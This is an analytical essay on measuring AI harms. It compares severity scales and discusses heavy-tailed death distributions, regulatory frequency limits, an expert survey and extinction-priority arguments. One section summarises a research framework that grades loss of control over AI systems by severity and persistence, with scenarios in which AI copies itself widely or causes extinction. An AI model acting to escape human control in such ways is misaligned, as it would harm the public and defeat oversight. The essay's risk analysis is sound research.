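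Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a grade one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. The project now reports that its tool agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wanted governments to use the same terms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The OECD defines a serious incident much as EU law does, so a single death or a serious violation of rights can be enough. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope, a test that resembles the American one for federal disaster aid. None of the three definitions has a numerical threshold above a single death.

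### Severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to give policymakers a more usable definition of losing control of an AI system. They propose three degrees:

- **Deviation:** the system causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great, and containing it is difficult but possible.
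- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The degrees depend on severity and persistence. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare halting that process to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up.

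Persistence is a useful addition because a death count doesn't show how much harm is still to come. Suppose two AI-run cyberattacks have each killed 100 people. If engineers can end the first by unplugging one server, but the second has copied itself to thousands of computers, the second is more urgent.

In practice, though, Stix and colleagues did not measure persistence separately. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence:

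score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

A loss of $5 billion scores about 66 on both axes whether it lasts an hour or a year. All 12 scenarios so lie on one diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues say persistence was hard to estimate from the scenarios and invite others to find a better measure.

Their lower threshold for bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and several other hazards was only $100 million. The upper limit of the bounded category is existential catastrophe, which is nearly 400,000 times the lower threshold.

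Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and the other four ended in extinction. This is more evidence that AI safety researchers think about disasters short of extinction, especially since the selection method probably favored extinction scenarios, whose harm is easy to estimate. But 12 scenarios is a small sample, and some of the bounded ones would be too large to count as mid-scale.

### Six levels from the Fibonacci sequence

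The most detailed numerical scale measures harm that an AI model might cause in the future. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors work out how a model could lead to harm, then choose one of six Harm Severity Levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

The upper end of each severity level comes from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The multiplication starts at the eighth number, 21:

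- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

After rounding, these become the minimum death tolls for levels 2 to 6. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the starting point because it gave practical thresholds. They wanted the levels to widen quickly because AI harms can cascade through society, but that doesn't make Fibonacci numbers more correct than, say, powers of 50.

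They then converted deaths into other kinds of harm. The first three levels imply a rate of $10 million per death, and the last column uses that rate for every level.

| Level | Minimum deaths | Minimum damage in the paper | Damage at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $7 billion |
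| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $5,000 trillion |

The figure for level 4 is probably missing a zero. The paper gives Hurricane Katrina as an example of level 3, but Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, which would put it in level 4 under the table's current figures. The lower figure for level 6 could be deliberate. At $10 million per death, the threshold would be about nine times the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues use for the top of their scale.

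The column for lost jobs has a clearer error. It equates about 300 people out of work for a year with one death, which gives 12 million people at level 4. Level 5 should then be around a billion, but the table has 15,000. Read literally, the table puts 20,000 lost jobs at the same level as the Second World War.

These errors are easy to fix. The scale also divides the mid-scale band better than the others do, because it puts 50 deaths in level 2 and 10 million in level 5.

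### Three events on every scale

Suppose AI clearly contributed to three events. A mistaken military strike kills 150 people. An outage at a model provider costs businesses $5 billion but kills nobody and ends within a day. A benefits agency's software sends false debt notices to 400,000 people, who pay an average of $2,000 they don't owe, or $800 million in total.

| Scale | Strike | Outage | False debts |
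|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible (physical harm) | Tangible (financial loss) | Tangible (financial loss) and intangible (rights) |
| MIT tracker | Graded mainly for physical harm | Graded mainly for financial loss and infrastructure | Graded mainly for financial loss, rights and psychological harm |
| OECD | Serious incident, possibly a disaster | Incident, or serious incident if vital services suffer badly | Probably a serious incident |
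| Apollo Research | Outside the scale if people kept control of the AI | Bounded by cost, but a deviation by ease of containment | At most a deviation |
| Harm Severity Levels | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Mid-scale band | Inside | Inside | Outside |

The Harm Severity Levels put all three events at the same level. At $10 million per death, the outage is equivalent to 500 deaths, the strike to 150 and the false debts to 80. Many people would reject ranking a one-day outage well above a strike that killed 150 people.

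The scale also has no column for rights, so the false debts count mainly as lost money. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar real case in the Netherlands, where a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused thousands of families. It describes both financial losses and discriminatory treatment.

The MIT tracker scores those harms separately, but it can't show which of the three events was worst because, as Mylius says, a level in one category isn't equivalent to the same level in another. A related rubric from MIT FutureTech starts its top grade at a million deaths or $100 billion, so neither the strike nor the outage would come close to that grade.

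The OECD scale depends on who suffers the harm. A town that loses 150 people may be unable to cope, while thousands of companies might absorb a $5 billion loss between them. Apollo's scale is about control, so it leaves out a strike that officers approved, however many people died. It also fits the outage badly, because none of its three degrees describes high damage with low persistence.

Grades also depend on what counts as one event. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a single harmful event or continuous episode as one incident. When it is unclear whether two records belong together, it keeps them separate, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. This is sensible for counting incidents, but it could turn the 400 hospital deaths in the earlier dosing example into 400 level 1 incidents, when together they belong in level 2. The MIT tracker has a similar limitation because it grades incidents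 individually, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up across many of them.

### The trouble with grades

Most severity grades form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without showing how much worse one is than another. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with using such scales to assess risk.

The simplest problem with existing scales is that events of very different severity can get the same grade. On the Harm Severity Levels, 41,000 deaths and 3.4 million deaths are both level 4.

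Another problem is that people treat grades as quantities. Engineers often multiply a severity grade by a likelihood grade to get a score. Suppose each step up in severity means ten times as many deaths, and each step up in likelihood means ten times the probability. An event with severity 5 and likelihood 1 then has the same expected deaths as one graded 3 on both. But their scores are 5 and 9, so multiplication makes rare, severe events look less important than they are.

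Even without multiplication, a table of grades can rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper gives an example based on an earlier version of the Pentagon's accident standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard would rate the second leak as the higher risk, although the first adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

The same thing can happen with the table that Wisakanto and colleagues use to turn severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. An AI failure with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two million people has severity level 4 and likelihood level 4, which gives a risk level of 4. A failure with a 1 in 5 chance of killing 30 people has severity level 2 and likelihood level 8, which gives a risk level of 5. The second failure ranks higher, although its expected harm is six deaths and the first's is 100. This happens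 because the first is near the top of both its bands and the second is near the bottom of both. The bands are so wide that this is a serious fault for anyone comparing mid-scale risks.

Finally, putting different harms in one level of a scale requires a judgment about how much each is worth relative to the others. Level 1 roughly equates one death, $10 million in damage, 300 people out of work for a year and the loss of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest. The thresholds discussed earlier imply anything from $1 million per death to $20 million per casualty. Whoever designs the scale sets these rates, and a different rate could reverse the order of the strike and the outage.

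### Can better scales avoid these problems?

One remedy is to use logarithmic bands of equal width, such as 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on. If likelihood has tenfold bands too, adding the grades makes sense:

log(expected harm) = log(probability) + log(severity)

The result is still approximate because each grade covers a tenfold range. The Harm Severity Levels are less suitable for this because the higher levels cover wider ranges.

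Krisper would rather have assessors estimate a range for each quantity than assign grades. A computer would then combine many random values from those ranges to estimate how likely losses of different sizes are. Wisakanto and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI has too little history for precise estimates, and that grades avoid false precision. They would accept a mediocre answer as long as it addresses the right question.

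An assessor can easily combine the two approaches by recording "20,000 to 60,000 deaths" and noting that this covers levels 3 and 4. Other people can then calculate with the range, which they couldn't recover from the grade alone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly records a lower and an upper bound for past incidents in the harm's own unit, such as the number of people injured. Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike differ, but they all fall in level 2, so the disagreement doesn't affect the grade.

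Scoring each kind of harm separately avoids the need for exchange rates between them. Vei and colleagues argue that ordinal grades are reasonable where exact numbers would be arbitrary, and they cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. This is a good reason to use rough grades for violations of rights, but a weaker one for deaths, which people can usually count or estimate.

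Separate scores, however, don't produce a single list of priorities. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, tried to get closer to one by measuring how concentrated each kind of harm was across severity grades in 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. They found the most concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms. A highly concentrated category doesn't necessarily have more total harm, since nearly all its incidents may be negligible and only a few severe. Giudici and colleagues suggest only that these categories may deserve a closer look.

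### How much did AI contribute?

A severity grade shows how bad an event was, but not how much AI contributed to it. The Minab strike was equally deadly whether the AI targeting system made the error more likely or had no effect. The OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", could cover both a faulty program that kills patients and a program that passes on someone else's mistake.

Some scales combine severity and causation in one grade. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's scale for harm to patients, in which the "death" grade requires that the incident caused or hastened the death "on the balance of probabilities". If there is a 40% chance that faulty software killed a patient, the case doesn't qualify, so its grade shows neither the death nor the doubt about its cause.

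The MIT tracker comes closer to separating the two, because it grades harm as direct, indirect or inferred. But these labels describe how a harm relates to the incident, so they don't show how much AI contributed to the incident. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes separate fields for an incident's severity and its causes, which is a better starting point.

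The second field could have its own grades, such as the four suggested below. These grades are not part of an existing standard, and the examples come from cases discussed earlier.

| AI's role | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The harm would almost certainly not have happened without the AI system's error | The hypothetical dosing error at 400 hospitals |
| Contributor | The system made the harm more likely or worse, together with other causes | The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 |
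| Present | People were using the system, but it probably did not cause the harm | Iran Air flight 655, where the ship's computer was right |
| Unresolved | The evidence is secret, missing or in conflict | Minab |

The Patriot and Iran Air cases involved older automated systems that some people wouldn't call AI, but the same test works for them.

Multiplying the deaths by AI's share of the blame would be a mistake because causes often depend on each other. If a strike that killed 150 people needed both an outdated record and an officer who trusted the software too much, fixing either would have saved all 150. The shares would also be guesses, and a guess of 30% would reduce the count to 45, below the 50-death threshold.

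A separate field for AI's role would give companies and armed forces something new to dispute, and they might keep evidence secret so that a case stays "unresolved". Any count of possible AI catastrophes should therefore include unresolved cases, with their full death tolls. If the Pentagon publishes its investigation of Minab, researchers could then change the entry for AI's role without regrading the harm.

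## How much of the expected harm lies in the middle of the range?

Severity scales don't show how often events of each size happen. Mid-scale AI catastrophes might cause most of the expected harm, or nearly all of it might come from small accidents or from a few enormous disasters. Which of these is true depends mostly on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

### Heavy tails

Deaths in wars and epidemics have a heavy tail, so one event can kill more people than all the others combined. Adult height, by contrast, has a thin tail, and the tallest person in a crowd of 1,000 barely raises the average.

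The simplest heavy-tailed model is a power law. Suppose one AI accident a year kills at least ten people, and the chance that it kills more than x people is:

P(more than x deaths) = (10/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large accidents become rare, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, one accident in ten kills more than 100 people and one in 100 kills more than 1,000. If α is 0.5, about one in three kills more than 100 and one in ten kills more than 1,000.

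To find the expected deaths from accidents that kill between a and b people, multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results. The probability density at x, meaning the rate at which the formula above falls there, is α × 10^α × x^(−α−1). Multiplying this by x and integrating from a to b gives:

expected deaths per year = α × 10^α × (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) ÷ (1 − α)

If α is exactly 1, this formula would require dividing by zero, and the integral is instead 10 × ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the mid-scale band, that gives 10 × ln(200,000), or about 122 deaths a year. The table shows expected deaths per year for three values of α.

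| Deaths in the accident | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| 50 to 10 million | 13 | 122 | 9,978 |
| 10 million to 8 billion | 0.03 | 67 | 272,843 |

The middle band has the most expected deaths only if α is between about 0.93 and 1.43. If α is higher, small accidents do the most expected harm, and if it is lower, the largest ones do.

The middle band's total is also larger because the band is so wide. When α is 1, every tenfold range of death tolls contributes the same 23 deaths a year, and the middle band covers more than five of these ranges while the top band covers fewer than three. If the top band started at 1 million deaths instead of 10 million, the middle band would account for 99 deaths a year instead of 122, and the top band for 90 instead of 67.

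The harm is also spread unevenly within the band. At α = 1.5, accidents with 50 to 1,000 deaths account for 78% of the middle band's expected deaths. At α = 0.5, accidents with 1 million to 10 million deaths account for 69%.

The table leaves out death tolls above the world's population of roughly 8 billion, although the formula assigns them some probability. At α = 0.5, that probability is about 1 in 28,000 a year. Counting each such outcome as the death of everyone alive would add 283,000 expected deaths a year and roughly double the top band's total. At α = 1, it would add only ten expected deaths a year. Neither figure includes future generations.

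### Exponents from wars, disasters and epidemics

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) fitted power laws to several databases. Its exponents describe the probability density, which makes them one higher than α, so the table shows each exponent minus one.

| Events | α |
|---|---|
| Wars and other conflicts (three databases) | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Earthquakes | 0.51 |
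| Wildfires | 0.51 |
| Storms | 0.65 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 0.81 |
| All disasters, including epidemics and droughts | 0.48 |

All of these are below 0.93, so if AI accidents followed any of them across the whole range, the top band would account for most of the expected deaths.

But power laws fitted to past events can fail badly when extended to much larger ones. Suppose 100 disasters a year kill at least ten people, which is probably an underestimate. With α = 0.48, one of them would kill more than 10 million people about every eight years, but disasters that large are much less frequent. For disasters as a whole, frequency must therefore fall faster with size than the fitted exponent implies.

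Researchers have argued over this problem for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied the death tolls of major epidemics over about 2,500 years and found an extremely heavy tail, with α below 1. *COVID-19* (2020), a statistical study of infections and deaths, explains that a power law has a finite average only if its exponent, α, is above 1. Otherwise, each tenfold step up in size adds at least as much expected harm as the step before, and the total grows without limit. Epidemics can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb describe the risk as large but finite.

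Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that nobody should base decisions about such risks on the expected average. This is a fair objection to relying on the table of expected deaths when α is low, because a historical average can look modest for centuries and then jump after one event.

However, the evidence for such a low exponent is weaker than it looks. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyzed the 72 epidemics. A power law with α = 0.344 fitted those with more than about 33,000 deaths. But a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted the whole set well, and its average is finite. That average is still roughly 25 million deaths per epidemic on the fitted figures, so changing the model doesn't necessarily increase the middle band's share of the expected harm by much.

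*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) found that the estimated exponent α rises past 1 as researchers restrict the data to larger epidemics. The estimate also rises this way in simulated log-normal data. So there may be no single α to report, even for a type of disaster with more than two thousand years of records.

The exponent also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) found values of α spread broadly around 1.5 for individual events within wars, compared with about 0.6 for whole wars. The same fighting can therefore seem to do most of its harm through small events if researchers count attacks, or through giant ones if they count wars. AI accidents would raise the same difficulty. If each of the 400 hospital deaths in the earlier dosing example were counted as a separate event, each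 would be too small for the model to include.

None of these exponents can simply be applied to AI. Only a few accidents with more than 50 deaths might count as AI accidents, and AI's role in them is disputed. AI accidents also have different mechanisms. The number of people in a building limits how many a misdirected missile can kill, but an engineered germ can spread from one victim to the next.

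A small share of accidents can account for most of the expected deaths if their death tolls have a very heavy tail. Suppose 99% of fatal AI accidents follow the power law with α = 1.5 and 1% follow the one with α = 0.5. The middle band then has 113 expected deaths a year and the top band has about 2,700. Someone who studied only the common accidents would conclude that accidents with more than 10 million deaths add very little to the total.

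### Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years

Regulators of chemical plants also have to compare frequent small accidents with rare large ones. One of their tools is the frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. The power law above is an FN-curve. On logarithmic axes, it is a straight line that falls more steeply when α is higher.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses one point on such a curve as a limit. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Even when a risk is below the limit, the operator must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

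HSE based the limit on a political judgment about the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames. After studies of the plants, ministers decided that the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In 2025 it said that it was moving the framework to new web pages but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

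About 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion in later estimates. The criterion therefore identifies a small group of sites for attention, which a threshold of 50 deaths could not do without a frequency.

An equivalent limit for AI would have to specify whether it applies to each developer or to all of them combined. If 20 developers each meet the limit with exactly a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing such an accident, and the risks are independent, society faces a combined chance of about 1 in 250 a year, roughly 20 times the risk from any one developer.

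Regulators also have to decide how the limit should change for larger accidents. If an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times as rare, one with 500 deaths becomes intolerable when its probability exceeds 1 in 50,000 a year. A regulator who is more averse to large accidents than this might set the limit at 1 in 500,000.

HSE supports some extra caution. British operators can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's guidance for major hazard sites, quotes a principle that this judgment should take into account "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The fire researcher Rasbash thought statistics on fatal fires also indicated an aversion to catastrophe, but fires that kill many people might be rare simply because few buildings hold enough people.

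A large accident can do harm that a death count leaves out, for example by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community, which is a reason to be extra averse to large accidents. But this extra aversion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose that, for the same money, a regulator can prevent either 100 deaths in separate accidents or one accident with 60 deaths. If it counts each death in the large accident double, it will prevent that accident, and 40 more people will die than if it had prevented the separate ones.

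It seems better to estimate the additional harm directly. If an accident would close the only hospital in a region, the regulator can also count the patients who would die for lack of care, without treating the first 60 deaths as worse than others. HSE acknowledges that there are no agreed weights for comparing, say, a child's death with an elderly person's, or for dread of a particular cause of death.

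### What 272 experts expected

There are too few AI accidents to fit a curve, so the main alternative is to ask people. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

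For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five grades of harm, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no additional precautions against AI risks (business as usual), then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average chance they gave the top grade, "catastrophic", for the five risks with the highest average severity.

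| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

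Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, only five were above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained above 5%.

We can't add up these percentages, because one disaster could belong to several categories. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all the categories described the same possible disasters, that chance might be no higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

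The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them. Overreliance on AI, the category closest to officers trusting targeting software too much, came eighth but ranked only 20th by average severity. Every expert could choose any risk in this vote, so the difference in rank may partly reflect the views of people outside each specialty.

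The experts rated national security, information and finance as the most vulnerable sectors. They thought that AI users and the public were most exposed to harm, but that governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for preventing it.

### Most of the middle in one grade

The survey's grades cover ten kinds of harm. This table shows three of them.

| Grade | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
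|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | None, or minor irregularities |
| Minor | None, but severe injuries possible | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | About 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

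The "severe" grade runs from 100 to 1 million deaths, which covers four of the roughly five tenfold steps in the mid-scale band. Accidents with 50 to 99 deaths fall in the grade below, and those with 1 million to 10 million fall in the grade above. An expert who gave 30 points to "severe" might have been thinking of an accident with 150 deaths or one with 900,000.

The paper's text gives percentages for "catastrophic" but shows the results for "severe" only in a chart. The average severity still puts some limits on the "severe" results. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, this average is the sum of each grade, from 1 to 5, multiplied by its probability. For dangerous capabilities, the average is 3.49. The catastrophic grade contributes 5 × 0.215 = 1.075, so the other four grades, with a combined probability of 78.5%, contribute the remaining 2.415.

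If s is the probability of "severe" and all the rest is "substantial", then:

4s + 3 × (0.785 − s) = 2.415, so s = 0.06

If all the rest is "negligible", the 3 becomes a 1 and s is 0.54. The experts therefore gave "severe" harm from dangerous capabilities an average probability between about 6% and 54%, which is too wide a range to show whether they thought it was more likely than catastrophic harm. For false information, the range is about 18% to 64%. Even the low end is above the 12.8% for catastrophe, so they thought severe harm was more likely.

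Even an exact figure would not give the probability of a mid-scale death toll, because the grades also cover other kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest grade that any one kind of harm could reach, so a $200 million fraud that injures no one counts as severe. The catastrophic grade has the same problem. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* put the risk of dangerous AI weapons capabilities, or of mass harm that "could kill millions", at about one in five. But the experts could also have been thinking of a $100 billion loss or a global loss of privacy.

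Some experts were evidently adding up losses over time. One explained a rating for false information by pointing to the worldwide cost of scams, "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The rubric's threshold is $100 billion, so this expert had apparently spread it over five years, at $20 billion a year. Scams that cost that much each year may do great harm, but they aren't a single accident and can't be placed on an FN-curve.

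Saeri and colleagues are open about many of the study's limits:

- The experts are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than such forecasters do.
- People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.
- The kinds of harm within a grade may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.
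- A loss of $50 billion fits no grade. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, and this left a gap.
- Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.
- The survey did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost.

In a discussion of *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Slattery's forum post announcing the results, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not only AI. Inequality, scams and authoritarian governments all existed before AI, so experts may have attributed to AI some harm that would happen anyway.

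Saeri and colleagues say many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, or 100 times HSE's limit. The comparison is a reason for concern, but the limit covers deaths from one industrial activity, while the survey covers many kinds of harm from AI worldwide.

### Catastrophe at 800 million deaths

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths. The whole mid-scale band lies below that threshold, so an AI disaster that killed 10 million people would not count.

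Saeri and colleagues also say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This isn't strong confirmation, because the Metaculus question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

The different thresholds could explain the whole gap between the survey and the tournaments. Under a power law, an event with more than 1 million deaths is 800^α times as likely as one with more than 800 million. The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 61 times the highest tournament estimate and 2,150 times the lowest. An α of about 0.62 would produce the first ratio, and an α of about 1.15 would produce the second.

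This range is not a reliable estimate of α for AI, because it contains 0.93, the value at which the largest share of expected harm shifts from the top band to the middle, and because it assumes that the whole 21.5% refers to death tolls. If only a tenth of it does, the range becomes about 0.27 to 0.80, and the top band has the largest share throughout. A survey limited to deaths, with separate questions for 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million, would give a much better idea of how experts divide the expected harm.

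## Should preventing extinction come first?

Estimates of expected deaths usually count only the people a disaster would kill. Some philosophers think this leaves out most of what is at stake, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If they are right, slightly reducing the risk of extinction could be worth more than preventing any mid-scale catastrophe.

### From three outcomes to a rule

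In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. With about 8 billion people alive today, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill only 80 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the 99% war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

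Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British people a similar question, with 80% of people dying instead of 99%. In the basic version, 23% of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order thought the difference between 80% and everyone dying was the bigger one. The share was 50% when the question mentioned the long-term consequences, and 77% when participants were told that survivors would have a long and wonderful future. Most people's first reaction is therefore to disagree with Parfit, but their answer depends a lot on how they think about the future.

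Bostrom put numbers on the loss. Suppose the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century:

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation, ten times the death toll of the largest mid-scale catastrophe. Bostrom proposes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb "maxipok" and says it isn't absolute, since there are other moral ends.

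The philosopher Toby Ord made a related case in *The Precipice* (2020). The Effective Altruism Forum page *Ethics of existential risk* lists his five possible grounds for concern: the future, the present, the past, humanity's virtues as a civilization, and its significance in the cosmos. Only the first, the source of the enormous numbers, clearly depends on how many people might live later.

To get from those numbers to a priority for extinction, the argument needs several assumptions:

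- Lives that never begin are a loss comparable to lives cut short, and these losses add up.
- If humanity avoids extinction soon, it has a good chance of lasting a very long time.
- A tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth its full expected value.
- Nothing else that people can do now would affect the distant future as much.

### How long would humanity last?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that future people count fully, but questions whether there would be so many of them. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If it is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. These chances add up to four expected centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the total to 4.1, so the reduction is worth a tenth of a century of human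 life. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

This makes a huge difference to Bostrom's example. In Thorstad's model, preventing extinction this century saves the present century and an expected four more. With a billion people per century, a 1 in 100 million cut in this century's risk saves:

(1 ÷ 100 million) × 5 centuries × 1 billion lives per century = 50 lives

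That is the bottom of the mid-scale band, not ten times the top. A large cut in risk would still be very valuable, since going from 20% to 18% would save 100 million lives on the same assumptions. Thorstad's model is therefore a good reason to compare the sizes of the available cuts, but not a reason to ignore extinction.

Many people who think the risk is high also expect it to fall once humanity learns to manage dangerous technology. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows how many centuries of human life the same one-tenth cut would be worth if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then drops.

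| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and its table both give 16.

Reducing extinction risk now has enormous value only if the danger passes soon and the risk afterward is extremely low. Thorstad considers two reasons to expect this, that humanity will become wiser and that richer societies will spend more on safety, and finds neither convincing. But he sets aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks.

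*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes use of this gap. Superintelligent AI might be a danger that humanity faces once, unlike asteroids, which threaten it in every century. It might also turn out to be impossible. The reply therefore suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. At 5%, Bostrom's tiny cut is worth:

(1 ÷ 100 million) × 5% × 10^16 lives = 5 million lives

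The reply describes the 5% as a subjective judgment. So the same action could be worth 50 lives or 5 million, depending on a probability that nobody knows how to check.

Preventing one kind of catastrophe is worth less when others are likely, because people saved from a pandemic might still die in a war. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates an earlier estimate for a $250 billion program that cuts the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One version of that estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if total existential risk is 20% a century, but hardly changes if it is 1%. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. Believing that total risk is high therefore weakens the case for putting extinction first, unless the danger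 is temporary.

### Do people who may never exist count?

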